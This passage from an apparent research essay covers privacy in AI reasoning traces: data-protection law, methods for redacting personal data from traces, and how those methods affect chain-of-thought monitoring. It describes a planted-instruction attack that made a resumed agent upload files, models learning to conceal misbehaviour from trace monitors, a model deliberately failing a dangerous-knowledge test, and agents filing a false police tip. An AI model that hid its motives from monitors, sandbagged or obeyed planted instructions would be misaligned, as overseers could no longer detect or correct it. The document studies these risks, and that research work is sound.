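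Requests to anonymise a session repeatedly led models to reread the conversation and list in their reasoning the values they had to remove. In one published example, a coding model recalled the API keys that had to be removed before the user could share a project. Green and colleagues described this kind of recall. Here it defeats the purpose of the request, because the secrets end up in the one part of the file that the user cannot inspect.

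The researchers also warned that a shared session can harm the person who receives it. In their tests, a published session contained a block with hidden instructions. When someone resumed the session, the instructions led that person's agent to upload files to an outsider. The person had no way to see the instructions.

The researchers reported the flaw to the providers before publishing, and their attacks then stopped working. They advise removing all reasoning blocks from a transcript before sharing it if the agent had access to anything private. Without those blocks, nobody else can resume the session where it stopped, which matters to researchers who publish long, expensive runs so that others can continue them.

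Published sessions probably contain less personal data than private logs, since people tend to share sessions they think are harmless. The researchers expect more personal data in local session files and in the records of working services, but nobody has measured it.

### Duties to delete and duties to log

In the European Union, one law limits how long a company may keep a trace, and another can require it to keep logs.

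The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. A company must limit the data to what it needs for those purposes and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. People can ask for a copy of their data under Article 15 and, in many cases, have it erased under Article 17. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data needed for legal claims.

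The Article 6 test for a compatible use resembles contextual integrity. A company has to consider the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person, and the consequences of the new use. By that standard, keeping the employee's trace for 30 days to check for misuse is easier to defend than keeping it for years to train models.

In its notice, Google cites "legitimate interests" as its legal ground for processing other people's data when Gemini acts for a user, for instance to summarise an email from a named contact. That ground can be enough for ordinary data, but for health data the GDPR generally requires a further one, such as explicit consent. A colleague who mentions sick leave in an email has not given Google that consent.

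The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply to hiring and similar uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. A company that cites the Act as its reason for keeping logs should therefore check which date applies to it.

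The two laws conflict less than they seem to. A travel assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its operator can't use the AI Act to justify keeping a long record of the employee's appointments. Data protection law also overrides Articles 19 and 26 where it provides otherwise. Article 12 covers events and doesn't mention reasoning traces, so a log could record that an agent opened a file, called a tool and sent a message, but leave out what it wrote to itself in between.

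A harder case is an agent that rejects a job applicant. The event log shows that it read the CV, gave a low score and sent a refusal. The trace might show that it guessed from a two-year gap in the CV that the applicant had been ill. The employer may never discover the discrimination without the trace, but keeping it means storing a guess about a stranger's health for six months, where anyone with access to the log can read it. The best reason to keep the trace is that it could help the applicant, which is also a reason to restrict who else may use it and for what.

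Employers in this position cannot rely on the model's provider to keep their logs. If Anthropic deletes API data after 30 days, a business that must keep logs for six months has to store its own. With a hosted model, it can save only a summary of the model's reasoning and a block of data that no auditor can read.

### Whether a trace is the person's own data

The rights of access and erasure apply to a trace only if it is personal data. The GDPR defines the term broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show how this definition might apply.

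In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland failed an exam and asked to see the marked script. The court held that both the answers and the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data, since the comments expressed an opinion about the trainee's performance and could affect the trainee's career. A model's conclusion that the employee has cancer looks much like such a comment, because it is also a judgment about a particular person, regardless of who or what wrote it.

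In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted the legal analysis that an official had written about their cases. The court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. A trace contains similar passages, in which the model compares two airlines' refund rules. Under these rulings, the employee could probably obtain the sentences about the appointment, the illness and the travel dates, but not all the reasoning around them.

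A wrong conclusion about a person still relates to that person. Suppose the chemotherapy was for the employee's parent, but the assistant concluded it was for the employee. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the provider could reply that the trace accurately records what the model concluded. In *Nowak* the court accepted a similar point about exam answers, because an exam script is meant to record the candidate's mistakes. The provider's reply is weaker if anyone later treats the trace as information about the employee's health, because the mistake matters for that purpose.

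Access requests also conflict with the secrecy of traces. A provider that encrypts its models' reasoning to keep it from competitors will not want to send the text to anyone who asks for a copy. The GDPR allows for trade secrets, but under its preamble they should not lead a company to refuse all information. The provider could send the personal facts and withhold the rest, which fits the distinction in *YS*.

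It is less clear whether a sealed block is personal data for a business that holds nothing else. In the September 2025 ruling that Constantin cites, the court also accepted that data can be personal for a company that can identify someone but not for a recipient that can't. The business knows whose session the block came from and can send it back to a model that will use the contents, which weakens any argument it might make that it holds only meaningless characters. It is safer to treat the block as personal data and delete it when the task ends.

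People who never used the assistant have the same rights but much less chance of using them. The parent whose appointment appears in the employee's calendar could ask the provider for a copy of what the model wrote, but would first have to learn that an assistant had read the calendar. The provider also filed that text under the employee's account, so it would have to search the employee's records to answer the request.

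## Keeping personal data out of the reasoning, and what it does to monitoring

If a diagnosis never enters the reasoning trace, nobody has to find it, delete it or hand it over later. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep personal data out of traces, either by changing what the model writes or by editing the text afterwards. None of their methods catches everything, and some make the model noticeably worse at its tasks. Changing what the model writes could also make it harder to monitor, because a model that can leave out a patient's name when told to may also be able to leave out why it is doing something, which is the most important information for a monitor.

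### Placeholder instructions and sanitised examples

The easiest method is to instruct the model to write a placeholder such as "[PERSON]" or "[ID]" in the trace instead of the real value. Green and colleagues' models mostly ignored an instruction like this, though theirs made placeholders optional. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter one. It listed the kinds of data that count as personal, and required the model to replace all of them immediately and not to think about the originals.

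They compared this instruction with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Each of their 350 examples, mostly medical and financial, had a question, an answer and a trace leading to the answer without exposing protected data. In one, a user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number, and in the trace the model reasons only that both are protected and that it should refuse.

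Das and colleagues measured the share of each trace that repeated personal data from the prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini score the trace's privacy from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's results with no intervention, with the instruction and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Personal data as a share of the trace (none, instruction, fine-tuning) | Privacy score (none, instruction, fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
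| gpt-oss-20b | 5.0%, 5.8%, 0.1% | 93.1, 98.6, 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8%, 7.6%, 1.5% | 60.2, 80.2, 82.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0%, 1.3%, 0.8% | 66.5, 79.9, 91.7 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1%, 2.5%, 1.3% | 84.6, 99.0, 90.4 |

The table leaves out a fifth model, QwQ-32B, because the published drop in its share of personal data is larger than its starting share.

Das and colleagues conclude that an instruction works best for stronger models and that weaker ones need fine-tuning. They base this on the privacy scores, which were better with the instruction for gpt-oss, Phi-4 and QwQ. By the counts, fine-tuning did better for all four models in the table, and the instruction slightly increased the share of personal data for two of them. Neither measure is clearly better. The count depends on the length of the trace, so a short trace that repeats one name can look worse than a long one that repeats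 three, and the score depends on another model's judgment. The evidence that fine-tuning reduces leaks is good, but the rule about stronger and weaker models is doubtful.

One published trace suggests why placeholders can backfire. A user asked gpt-oss to write an announcement of an employee's promotion that left out the name, staff number and email address. The model repeated all three in its reasoning while working out what to replace, and one placeholder it considered was the real email address in square brackets.

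Neither method made the answers much less useful on this test. GPT-4o-mini also scored usefulness, and every average stayed above 95 out of 100. Leaks remained most common when the prompt contained manipulation, such as claims of authority or urgency. Das and colleagues also warn that an instruction gives only a soft guarantee, because a prompt injection or a conflicting user request can weaken it.

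### Filters that scrub the trace

A filter searches the text a model has written, without changing the model itself. Ahrend and colleagues tested five filters on step-by-step outputs from the six models in their leak tests. The simplest matched fixed patterns, such as an "@" for an email address or 12 to 19 digits for a credit card number. The second was a basic statistical classifier, and the third was GLiNER2, a small model built to find names and similar items in text. The last two were general language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus, which judged whether an output contained a leak.

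To compare filters, they used the F1 score, which combines how many leaks a filter catches with how many of its alarms are correct. They calculated it for each of the 11 types of personal data and then took a weighted average:

Risk-weighted F1 = Σ(*w* × F1) ÷ Σ*w*

The weight *w* is 1 for names, sexes, job titles and employers. It is 3 for dates of birth, phone numbers, personal email addresses and two kinds of computer address, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers. Credit card and social security numbers together contribute 18 of the total weight of 37, so they determine almost half of the result.

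GLiNER2 had the best average, 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for Opus. When all types of data were weighted equally, Opus led by 0.85 to 0.54. The choice of filter therefore depends on whether a developer worries more about card numbers or about catching as much personal data as possible.

How well a filter works also depends on the model that wrote the text. Opus scored above 0.99 on outputs from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, where simple pattern matching did best with 0.64. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning restates data in forms that filters do not recognise. GLiNER2 never scored below 0.62, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who expects to change models.

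These findings are of little help with the chemotherapy appointment, because health information was not among the 11 types and the study counted only exact repetition. An entry such as "oncology clinic, every second Tuesday" would match none of the patterns. A developer could ask a language model to look for health information, but the model would have to recognise an illness from hints, which is harder than finding a card number.

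A filter also processes the personal data, so if it runs on a different company's model, that company receives the diagnosis too. While developing their judge, Ahrend and colleagues found that it could write long replies that risked leaking more data, so they forbade repetition and required a fixed output format.

Whether filtering personal data out of the reasoning makes an agent less useful depends on when the filter runs. Models became less useful when Green and colleagues made them answer from an edited reasoning trace. Editing a copy of the trace after the agent has finished doesn't affect how well it does the task.

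### Steering the model's internal activity

A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. Developers can change the model's behaviour by adding other numbers to the activations as it runs, a technique called steering. *SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) used steering to make three models leak less personal data in their reasoning traces.

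They first recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it started to reason. They averaged the activations from cases where the trace went on to leak, which we can call *m*₁, and from cases where it did not, *m*₀. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which they scaled to a length of one:

*s* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

For each new prompt, they then changed the activations *H* at the final layer to

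*H*′ = *H* + *λs*

*λ* sets the strength of the push, and a negative value moves the model away from the cases that leaked. They used 15% of Green and colleagues' profile questions to find the direction, another 15% to choose *λ*, and the remaining 2,912 for testing.

Leaks fell from 72.7% to 59.5% of traces for QwQ-32B and from 38.5% to 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's figure of about 18% for both is the relative reduction, and QwQ still leaked in three traces out of five. QwQ's usefulness score rose from 0.81 to 0.84, while Llama's fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Leaks from the third model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 7.7% to 5.3%. Its low leak rate may be due to how little it did, since its usefulness score was only about 0.11 with or without steering.

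Steering needs no retraining, but it requires access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models don't have. Batra and colleagues also derived the steering direction from the same kind of question they tested it on, so it may not work for an agent going through an inbox. They applied it at the final layer but found the strongest signs of a coming leak a few layers earlier, so there may be room for improvement.

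### Teaching a model to follow instructions in its trace

A ban on repeating personal data is an instruction, and models often ignore instructions of any kind while they reason. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before extra training, the models followed 58% to 92% of instructions in their final answers on a general test, but only 34% to 42% in their reasoning traces. The researchers tried teaching the models to follow instructions in the traces, to see if this would protect privacy even when the training examples never mentioned privacy.

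They started with DeepSeek-R1's traces for school maths problems and had another model rewrite each trace to follow a randomly chosen instruction. The instructions set the format (such as bullet points), the style (such as the voice of Albert Einstein or the film pirate Jack Sparrow) or the kind of reasoning (such as working by elimination). The smallest training set had 1,000 examples. Two larger sets added instructions about the final answer.

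The versions that became best at following instructions in their traces became much worse at following them in their answers. The researchers therefore trained separate adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model without changing the rest. In their method, called Staged Decoding, the model writes its trace with one adapter, then the software swaps in another that suits answers better, and the model finishes its reply. In a timing test, the swap added 13 milliseconds, or 0.1% of the total time. With Staged Decoding, the models followed 42% to 76% of instructions in their traces.

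Staged Decoding raised privacy scores by an average of 21.65 points on PasswordEval and 22.69 on PEEP, where the score is 100 minus the percentage leaked. In PasswordEval, the model holds a secret that it may reveal only to a user who gives the right password, and it must keep both the secret and the password out of its trace. PEEP consists of 2,062 real chatbot conversations with the private details labeled, and the model must reply without repeating those details anywhere.

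These averages hide a loss. Separating traces from final answers, and averaging over the six models, gives the following scores.

| | PasswordEval, before | PasswordEval, after | PEEP, before | PEEP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 25.3 | 63.9 | 14.8 | 64.6 |
| Final answer | 83.0 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Combined | 44.5 | 66.2 | 46.4 | 69.1 |

(The combined PasswordEval score gives the trace double weight, because it covers both the secret and the password.)

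The traces leaked much less, but the final answers leaked more for four of the six models on PasswordEval and for five on PEEP. The smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, accounts for most of the increase in answer leaks on PasswordEval, and it was the only one whose combined score there went down. The researchers think it was too small to handle the change of adapters after so little training. The largest Qwen 3 model's trace score on PasswordEval rose from 12 to 90, while its answer score stayed above 99.

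This can be a bad tradeoff for an agent, because a diagnosis in the final answer reaches the travel desk, while one in the trace may reach the provider, a monitor or a log. A developer who trains a model to keep personal data out of its traces should check its answers again afterward.

The six models also became worse at mathematics. The average share of problems they solved in a harder maths test fell from 38% to 22%. Puerto and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set, which the models may have learned too narrowly, and partly to a trade-off between reasoning well and following instructions, which other researchers have also found. The loss was smaller on the privacy tests. Four models became slightly or clearly better at giving the secret to users who had the password, while the quality of replies on PEEP fell for five. Agents often need long chains of reasoning, so the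 maths result is probably more relevant to them.

For comparison, the researchers ran a filter that had labels for every secret and replaced each secret in the trace before the model answered. It scored between 87 and 100 on privacy, but the models became less useful in 8 of 12 cases. No filter in real use has such labels, so this result is an upper limit on what editing the trace could achieve. Staged Decoding came close to that limit only with the larger models.

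### When leaving out a name becomes leaving out a motive

Controllability is how far a model can shape the content or style of its own reasoning trace when told to. A hospital wants an agent with this ability so that it can plan a patient's care without writing down the patient's name. But the same ability to do the work while leaving part of it unwritten makes monitoring harder, because a model that can choose what to write is less likely to reveal that it means to cheat.

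The best-known warning comes from a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models by Baker and colleagues, which is cited by Puerto and colleagues and by Davies and Bearman. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, and based part of the reward on a monitor that read the model's reasoning traces. This was meant to stop misbehaviour, but such training can teach a model to conceal it instead, because the model can earn that part of the reward either by behaving well or by leaving its misbehaviour out of the traces.

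A penalty for personal data would work the same way. If training punishes a model for writing "cancer", the model can stop using the illness in its decisions or just stop mentioning it, and the traces will look the same. Das and colleagues suggest such a penalty as a next step for their work. Lan and colleagues' training scored only the final answer, so it did not directly penalize anything in the trace.

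Controllability is rising in some models even without privacy training. OpenAI found it higher in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forkast, a news site, reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Other companies' models have changed less. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for trace length.

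OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that two ordinary steps in building a model, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models, can increase controllability. It describes controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

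If this is right, avoiding privacy training will not be enough to keep traces informative, and the newest models might obey an instruction that older ones ignored. The privacy studies above used older models, most of them small. A model as controllable as Astra might leave the diagnosis out when the developer asks, without extra training. Users would then benefit somewhat from a change that has already made monitoring harder.

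Davies and Bearman regard the ability to control a trace as a likely prerequisite for active concealment, but point out that a model would also have to use the ability for that purpose and still complete its task. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

If models need to write down difficult plans to work them out, then training them to omit names need not stop a monitor from seeing those plans. A model can usually reason about "[PERSON]" as well as about a named patient, because the name contributes nothing to the argument, but it cannot work out the steps of a difficult plan if it replaces them with "[PLAN]".

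Unfortunately, a motive can be as short as a name. A model may not need to write down "I should fail this test on purpose" to act on it. Astra's deliberate errors on the test of dangerous knowledge were of this kind, and the monitor mostly missed them. Privacy training therefore seems more likely to interfere with detecting simple deception than with detecting long, complicated plans.

### Training without a monitor

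Puerto and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method could make models harder to monitor. They reply that they teach models to follow explicit instructions, and do not try to suppress any behaviour or train against a monitor. They also chose supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, to avoid the possible effects of reinforcement learning on monitorability.

This kind of training answers the worry about incentives well. Baker and colleagues' training could reward a model for hiding misbehaviour, because hiding it satisfied the monitor. Teaching a model to solve a sum in the voice of a pirate doesn't reward it for concealing sabotage or teach it that some thoughts are forbidden.

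But training can give a model a skill without giving it a reason to misuse it, and the study's results suggest that this skill is broad. The models practised on maths problems, formats and voices, and then became better at keeping passwords and private details out of their traces. This finding makes the method attractive, but it also makes it harder to argue that the skill wouldn't extend to hiding motives. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, found that harmless training in style can reduce what a model's trace discloses, and they list Puerto and colleagues' models among earlier ones built to control their traces.

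A model that reliably obeys a hospital's request to omit names might also obey an outsider who tells it to omit something else. Puerto and colleagues tested a related danger by planting an instruction to repeat the reasoning trace in the final answer. This attack reduced the privacy of answers less after the training than before it for five of the six models. So more obedient models were not generally easier to exploit in this way, though the attack asked them to reveal information rather than hide it.

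The reply also applies only to what Puerto and colleagues did, but they encourage providers to include similar examples in much larger training programmes and suggest changes to the reinforcement learning stage as future work. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that constraints at that stage may harm monitorability, and that nobody knows how much pressure a trace can take before that happens.

Their evaluation covered privacy, instruction-following and usefulness, but not monitorability. A provider could test this by giving the same model the same monitoring tests before and after training. It should run them with and without an instruction to hide information, because a model may reveal less whether or not it is asked to. Until a given model has been tested this way, the absence of a monitor from its training is weak evidence that monitors will work as well as before.

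### Editing a copy or changing what the model writes

These worries do not apply to a filter that edits only a stored copy. The filter runs after the model has written its trace and acted on it. The edit brings no reward or penalty, so it puts no pressure on the reasoning. A provider can let a monitor read the original and then save the edited version. With a hosted model, only the provider can do this.

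The privacy gain is smaller, though, because editing the copy protects the employee only from people who open the log later, such as an engineer or a litigant.

Fine-tuning and Staged Decoding change the model's weights or add to them, so they affect every trace the resulting model writes. Placeholder instructions and steering affect only the runs in which a developer uses them. With all four methods, no unedited version of the trace exists. If the model never writes down the illness, nobody can recover it from the trace when they need to know whether it affected a decision.

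The absence of personal information from a trace also doesn't show that the model ignored it. The calendar entry remains in the model's input, where it can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Someone who judges an agent by its trace alone might trust it more after privacy training, even if its decisions haven't changed.

If a provider trains its next model on edited traces, that model will learn to write like the edited copies, and the filter will have shaped its reasoning after all. A provider that wants to keep the advantage of editing copies should therefore not train on them.

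Filtering personal data out of the input avoids the conflict between privacy and monitoring more completely, because developers don't have to train the model to omit data it never received. This works only when the task doesn't require that data.

### The chemotherapy trace with a placeholder

Suppose the assistant writes, "Chemotherapy on Tuesday, so the employee cannot fly. The travel desk does not need the reason." A filter replaces "Chemotherapy" with "[HEALTH]" in the stored copy and leaves the rest unchanged.

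A monitor that reads only the edited version loses very little. It can see that the assistant found health information, used it to rule out a date and decided not to share it. If the trace had contained "I will mention [HEALTH] so that the desk waives the change fee", the monitor would detect a planned leak even though the illness was redacted. It could also catch an assistant that decided to send the whole calendar to the author of a hotel's web page.

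How much the monitor can learn depends largely on the placeholder's wording. If the filter wrote "[REMOVED]" in the sentence about the change fee, the missing text might be a frequent-flyer number, and the monitor could not tell whether sharing it would be a leak. Numbering the placeholders also helps, because "[EMAIL 1]" and "[EMAIL 2]" show that an agent has switched addresses. Using "[EMAIL]" for both would hide this.

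In other cases, the filter removes the evidence itself. Suppose an insurer's agent sets the price of a policy, and the law lets it consider a current heart condition but not a cancer the applicant recovered from years ago. The agent writes, "The applicant had chemotherapy in 2014, so raise the premium by 40%." The edited copy reads, "The applicant had [HEALTH], so raise the premium by 40%."

A monitor that sees only the edited copy cannot tell whether the agent broke the law, because a permitted reason could have produced the same sentence. The premium increase does not settle the question either, since insurers often raise premiums for lawful reasons. A more precise label, such as "[PAST CANCER]", would preserve the evidence but reveal the illness. In this case, no placeholder can hide the diagnosis from the monitor and still let it detect the violation.

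Running the monitor on the original reasoning before the filter edits it partly solves this problem. The monitor can then flag the decision, and the diagnosis never has to enter the ordinary log. But if the monitor misses the problem and the insurer keeps only the edited copy, an applicant who complains a year later will find that a placeholder has replaced the proof.

The applicant would be worse off if the insurer had trained its agent never to write about health in its trace. The agent might then write only, "Raise the premium by 40%." The medical history would still be in its input and could have determined the price, but the reason would not appear even in the original trace.

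## Limiting who reads the reasoning, and weighing safety against privacy

The insurance applicant needs the medical history to stay in the reasoning trace because it proves that the agent broke the law. A provider can leave a trace unedited and restrict who reads it, when, and for what purpose. Each restriction changes at least one of Nissenbaum's five parameters.

| Restriction | Parameter it changes | Effect on the flow |
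|---|---|---|
| Automated reading first | Recipient | A monitor reads every trace, and people read only those it flags |
| Redaction before human review | Information type | The reviewer sees a trace with names and illnesses masked |
| Aggregate analysis | Information type and data subject | Staff see patterns across many users instead of one person's session |
| Sealed computing | Recipient | The company that runs the computers cannot read what they process |
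| Short retention unless flagged | Transmission principle | Access to most traces ends after a fixed time |
| Access logs | Transmission principle | Anyone who opens a trace leaves a record of having done so |
| Policy enforced outside the model | Recipient and transmission principle | Software releases a trace only to people whom a written rule allows |

### How many traces people would read

Automated reading determines how many sessions ever reach a person, and this depends mostly on the monitor's false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative.

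Suppose a provider runs 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

False flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Sessions people read = 90 + 10,000 = 10,090

Harmful share = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

A monitor that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions therefore still sends reviewers more than a hundred harmless sessions for each harmful one.

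Now suppose another model rereads the flagged traces before any person does, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

Sessions people read = 81 + 100 = 181

Harmful share = 81 ÷ 181 ≈ 45%

The extra pass keeps people from reading about 9,900 harmless sessions, but it also misses nine additional harmful ones, or one for every 1,100 harmless sessions left unread. That privacy gain easily justifies missing nine cases of spam, but it may not justify missing even one attack on a hospital's computers. A provider could skip the extra pass for the most dangerous kinds of misuse and use it for everything else.

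The 1% is the least certain number, because the extra pass checks only traces that have already misled one monitor, and two similar models will probably make similar mistakes. If the pass kept 30% of the false flags, people would read about 3,080 sessions, fewer than 3% of them harmful.

Published tests of monitors often use much looser thresholds. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that real-world misuse is rare and that a company can escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic. But their benchmark allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, which would mean flagging a million harmless sessions in the example. A good score at that threshold is weak evidence that a monitor would be usable at this scale.

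The illustrative rate of harm, 0.001%, is at least plausible. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations from one week, so the figure may rest on only about five violating conversations. The figure also covers only one kind of misuse, in a chat product.

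Providers can also limit how much staff read in other ways. Staff often check a monitor by reading the sessions it flags. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes detectors for psychological risk in AI conversations, recommends testing them on synthetic and outside datasets instead. It also recommends running the detectors only on the AI's responses. This second measure would help less with an agent, because the agent's reasoning trace restates the user's data.

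A flag also doesn't have to go to a reviewer. If the assistant is about to send the employee's calendar to a stranger, the software can block the message and ask the employee, who already knows about the chemotherapy.

### What a reviewer can open

When a person does have to read the reasoning, they can be shown a masked version first. The reviewer would see "[HEALTH] on Tuesday" and could request the original by giving a reason. Masking would matter most for the thousands of false alarms, many of which a reviewer could probably dismiss without knowing anyone's illness.

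The evidence for redaction is mixed. The filters that Ahrend and colleagues tested looked for card numbers and email addresses but not illnesses, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filter misses sensitive details. In a case like the insurer's, the reviewer would need the original even if the filter worked.

Jenkins and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a paradox of traceability. An agent that could make a catastrophic medical error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate facts about patients, and others with access may use it for their own purposes. The experts at their workshop suggested layered audit trails, role-based access to incident records, and cryptographic checks to reveal tampering. They would judge such a system by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each get the answers they are entitled to without seeing irrelevant personal information.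 This standard is useful, but the workshop produced research directions, not tested designs.

Access logs have a longer history in hospitals, which record who opens a patient's file and have used those records to catch staff who looked up famous patients. A log doesn't stop someone from looking the first time, and it deters people only if somebody checks it. Someone outside the reviewer's own team should do the checking.

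### Aggregate analysis

Some safety questions, such as whether agents have begun to ignore instructions more often, concern thousands of sessions at once. Staff may be able to answer these without reading any individual session.

*Clio* (2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that summarizes groups of conversations. One model answers set questions about each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and drops groups that are too small. Another model describes the remaining groups, and a final model checks the descriptions for private data. In tests, Clio recovered the mix of topics in a synthetic dataset with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data. Anthropic says the tool gives its employees no access to raw conversations.

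The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 external researchers used it too. Anthropic believes theirs were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only descriptions and counts. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic staff reviewed every description before the teams received them, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3%, depending on the study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

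Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked the same design in a different way, by planting their own chats among synthetic medical chats and running a local copy of Clio on them. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, almost always correctly. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed a larger number. A model auditing the output did not reliably catch the leaks.

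Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward. The attacker would have to plant chats without knowing a study's sampling dates or questions, and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They are right that the Imperial audit does not address this objection, because it assumed an outsider working only from published results. The audit is good evidence that the released descriptions did not identify anyone, but it did not test what a determined attacker could make the tool produce.

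Aggregates can't stop a particular agent, so they can only supplement a monitor. Anthropic also warns researchers that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its prompts encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. A provider should therefore be slow to cite an alarming description as a reason for people to read more sessions.

### Sealed computing environments

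A sealed computing environment, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator cannot look into. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists three properties: unauthorised parties, including the host's operating system, cannot read the data inside; they cannot alter the code or data while the program runs; and outsiders can verify cryptographically which program is running.

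*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) illustrates the use of such environments with a person who asks an online model about a medical condition. That person may want assurance that the prompt and answer stay private and that the answer is trustworthy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same technology as a way to keep a computing provider from learning what its customers run.

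A provider could run both the agent and its monitor in such an environment and release only the monitor's verdict. The monitor would then check the employee's trace, but neither an administrator nor an intruder with the server's password could open it. Outside experts could also confirm which monitor had run.

The hardware does not determine whether the monitor is fair. A program that exported every trace mentioning an illness would pass the same cryptographic check, so users gain only if someone independent inspects the code. Someone also has to decide what the environment releases after the monitor flags a trace, and therefore what a reviewer may see. These security properties also do not show that a provider could run its largest models this way at a reasonable cost.

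### Deleting what the monitor did not flag

If the provider in the example deleted every unflagged trace within days, it would keep traces from 10,090 of the 10 million sessions, nearly all of them false alarms. Anthropic may hold a flagged consumer chat for up to two years, so such a rule protects wrongly flagged users only if the provider also deletes a trace once a reviewer or another automated check has dismissed the flag.

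Early deletion also destroys evidence. The ten harmful sessions that the monitor missed would disappear before anyone complained about them. In the Hugging Face incident, a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest sign, which was more than two months old when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep. A developer could therefore report an incident after deleting the reasoning traces that would have explained it. One reasonable compromise is to keep traces from internal tests for years, because they contain no customer data, and to delete customers' unflagged traces quickly.

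### Rules that the model cannot argue with

Privacy Conductor, a gate built by Thornton and colleagues, sits between an AI assistant and a clinic's records. It decides whether to allow access based on the requester's role, the setting they are acting in, the patients assigned to them, and the record's label. It never reads the request, so the wording cannot change its decision. A doctor can open a chart only if the policy allows doctors to see that kind of record and the patient is on the doctor's list. The gate refuses anything the policy does not clearly permit.

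A provider could guard traces in the same way, so that reviewers could open only the cases assigned to them. The difficulty is labeling the documents accurately. When language models wrote the labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 flows that the policy denied, and blocked between 26 and 100 of the 259 that it allowed. The models identified how sensitive a document was in 78% to 86% of cases, but reproduced the list of people allowed to see it in only 23% to 80%. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents do not determine who ought to receive it, so an accountable person has to decide.

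A provider can't label millions of traces by hand, but it can give every customer's trace the strictest label, whatever the trace contains. The test also assumed that everyone acted in good faith, so it doesn't show whether the gate would stop an employee determined to get around it.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies fixed rules to an agent's conduct, including rules about consent and erasure. Its checker blocked every violation that agents committed, provided the software had extracted the facts correctly, and raised no false alarms in 200 ordinary dialogues. This is encouraging, but the sample is small enough that the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

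### The case for monitoring users' sessions

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter treat scrutability as a condition of accountability, because people who cannot monitor an AI system cannot properly hold anyone responsible for what it does. In one incident they list from 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In a case like that, the police would want to know whether a user had asked for the report, a web page had planted the idea, or the agent had made it up. The reasoning trace may be the only record that shows which of these happened.

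Jenkins and colleagues add that a person overseeing an agent needs to understand what happened and have the power and authority to intervene. Someone who sees only the final answer may miss an error made several tool calls earlier.

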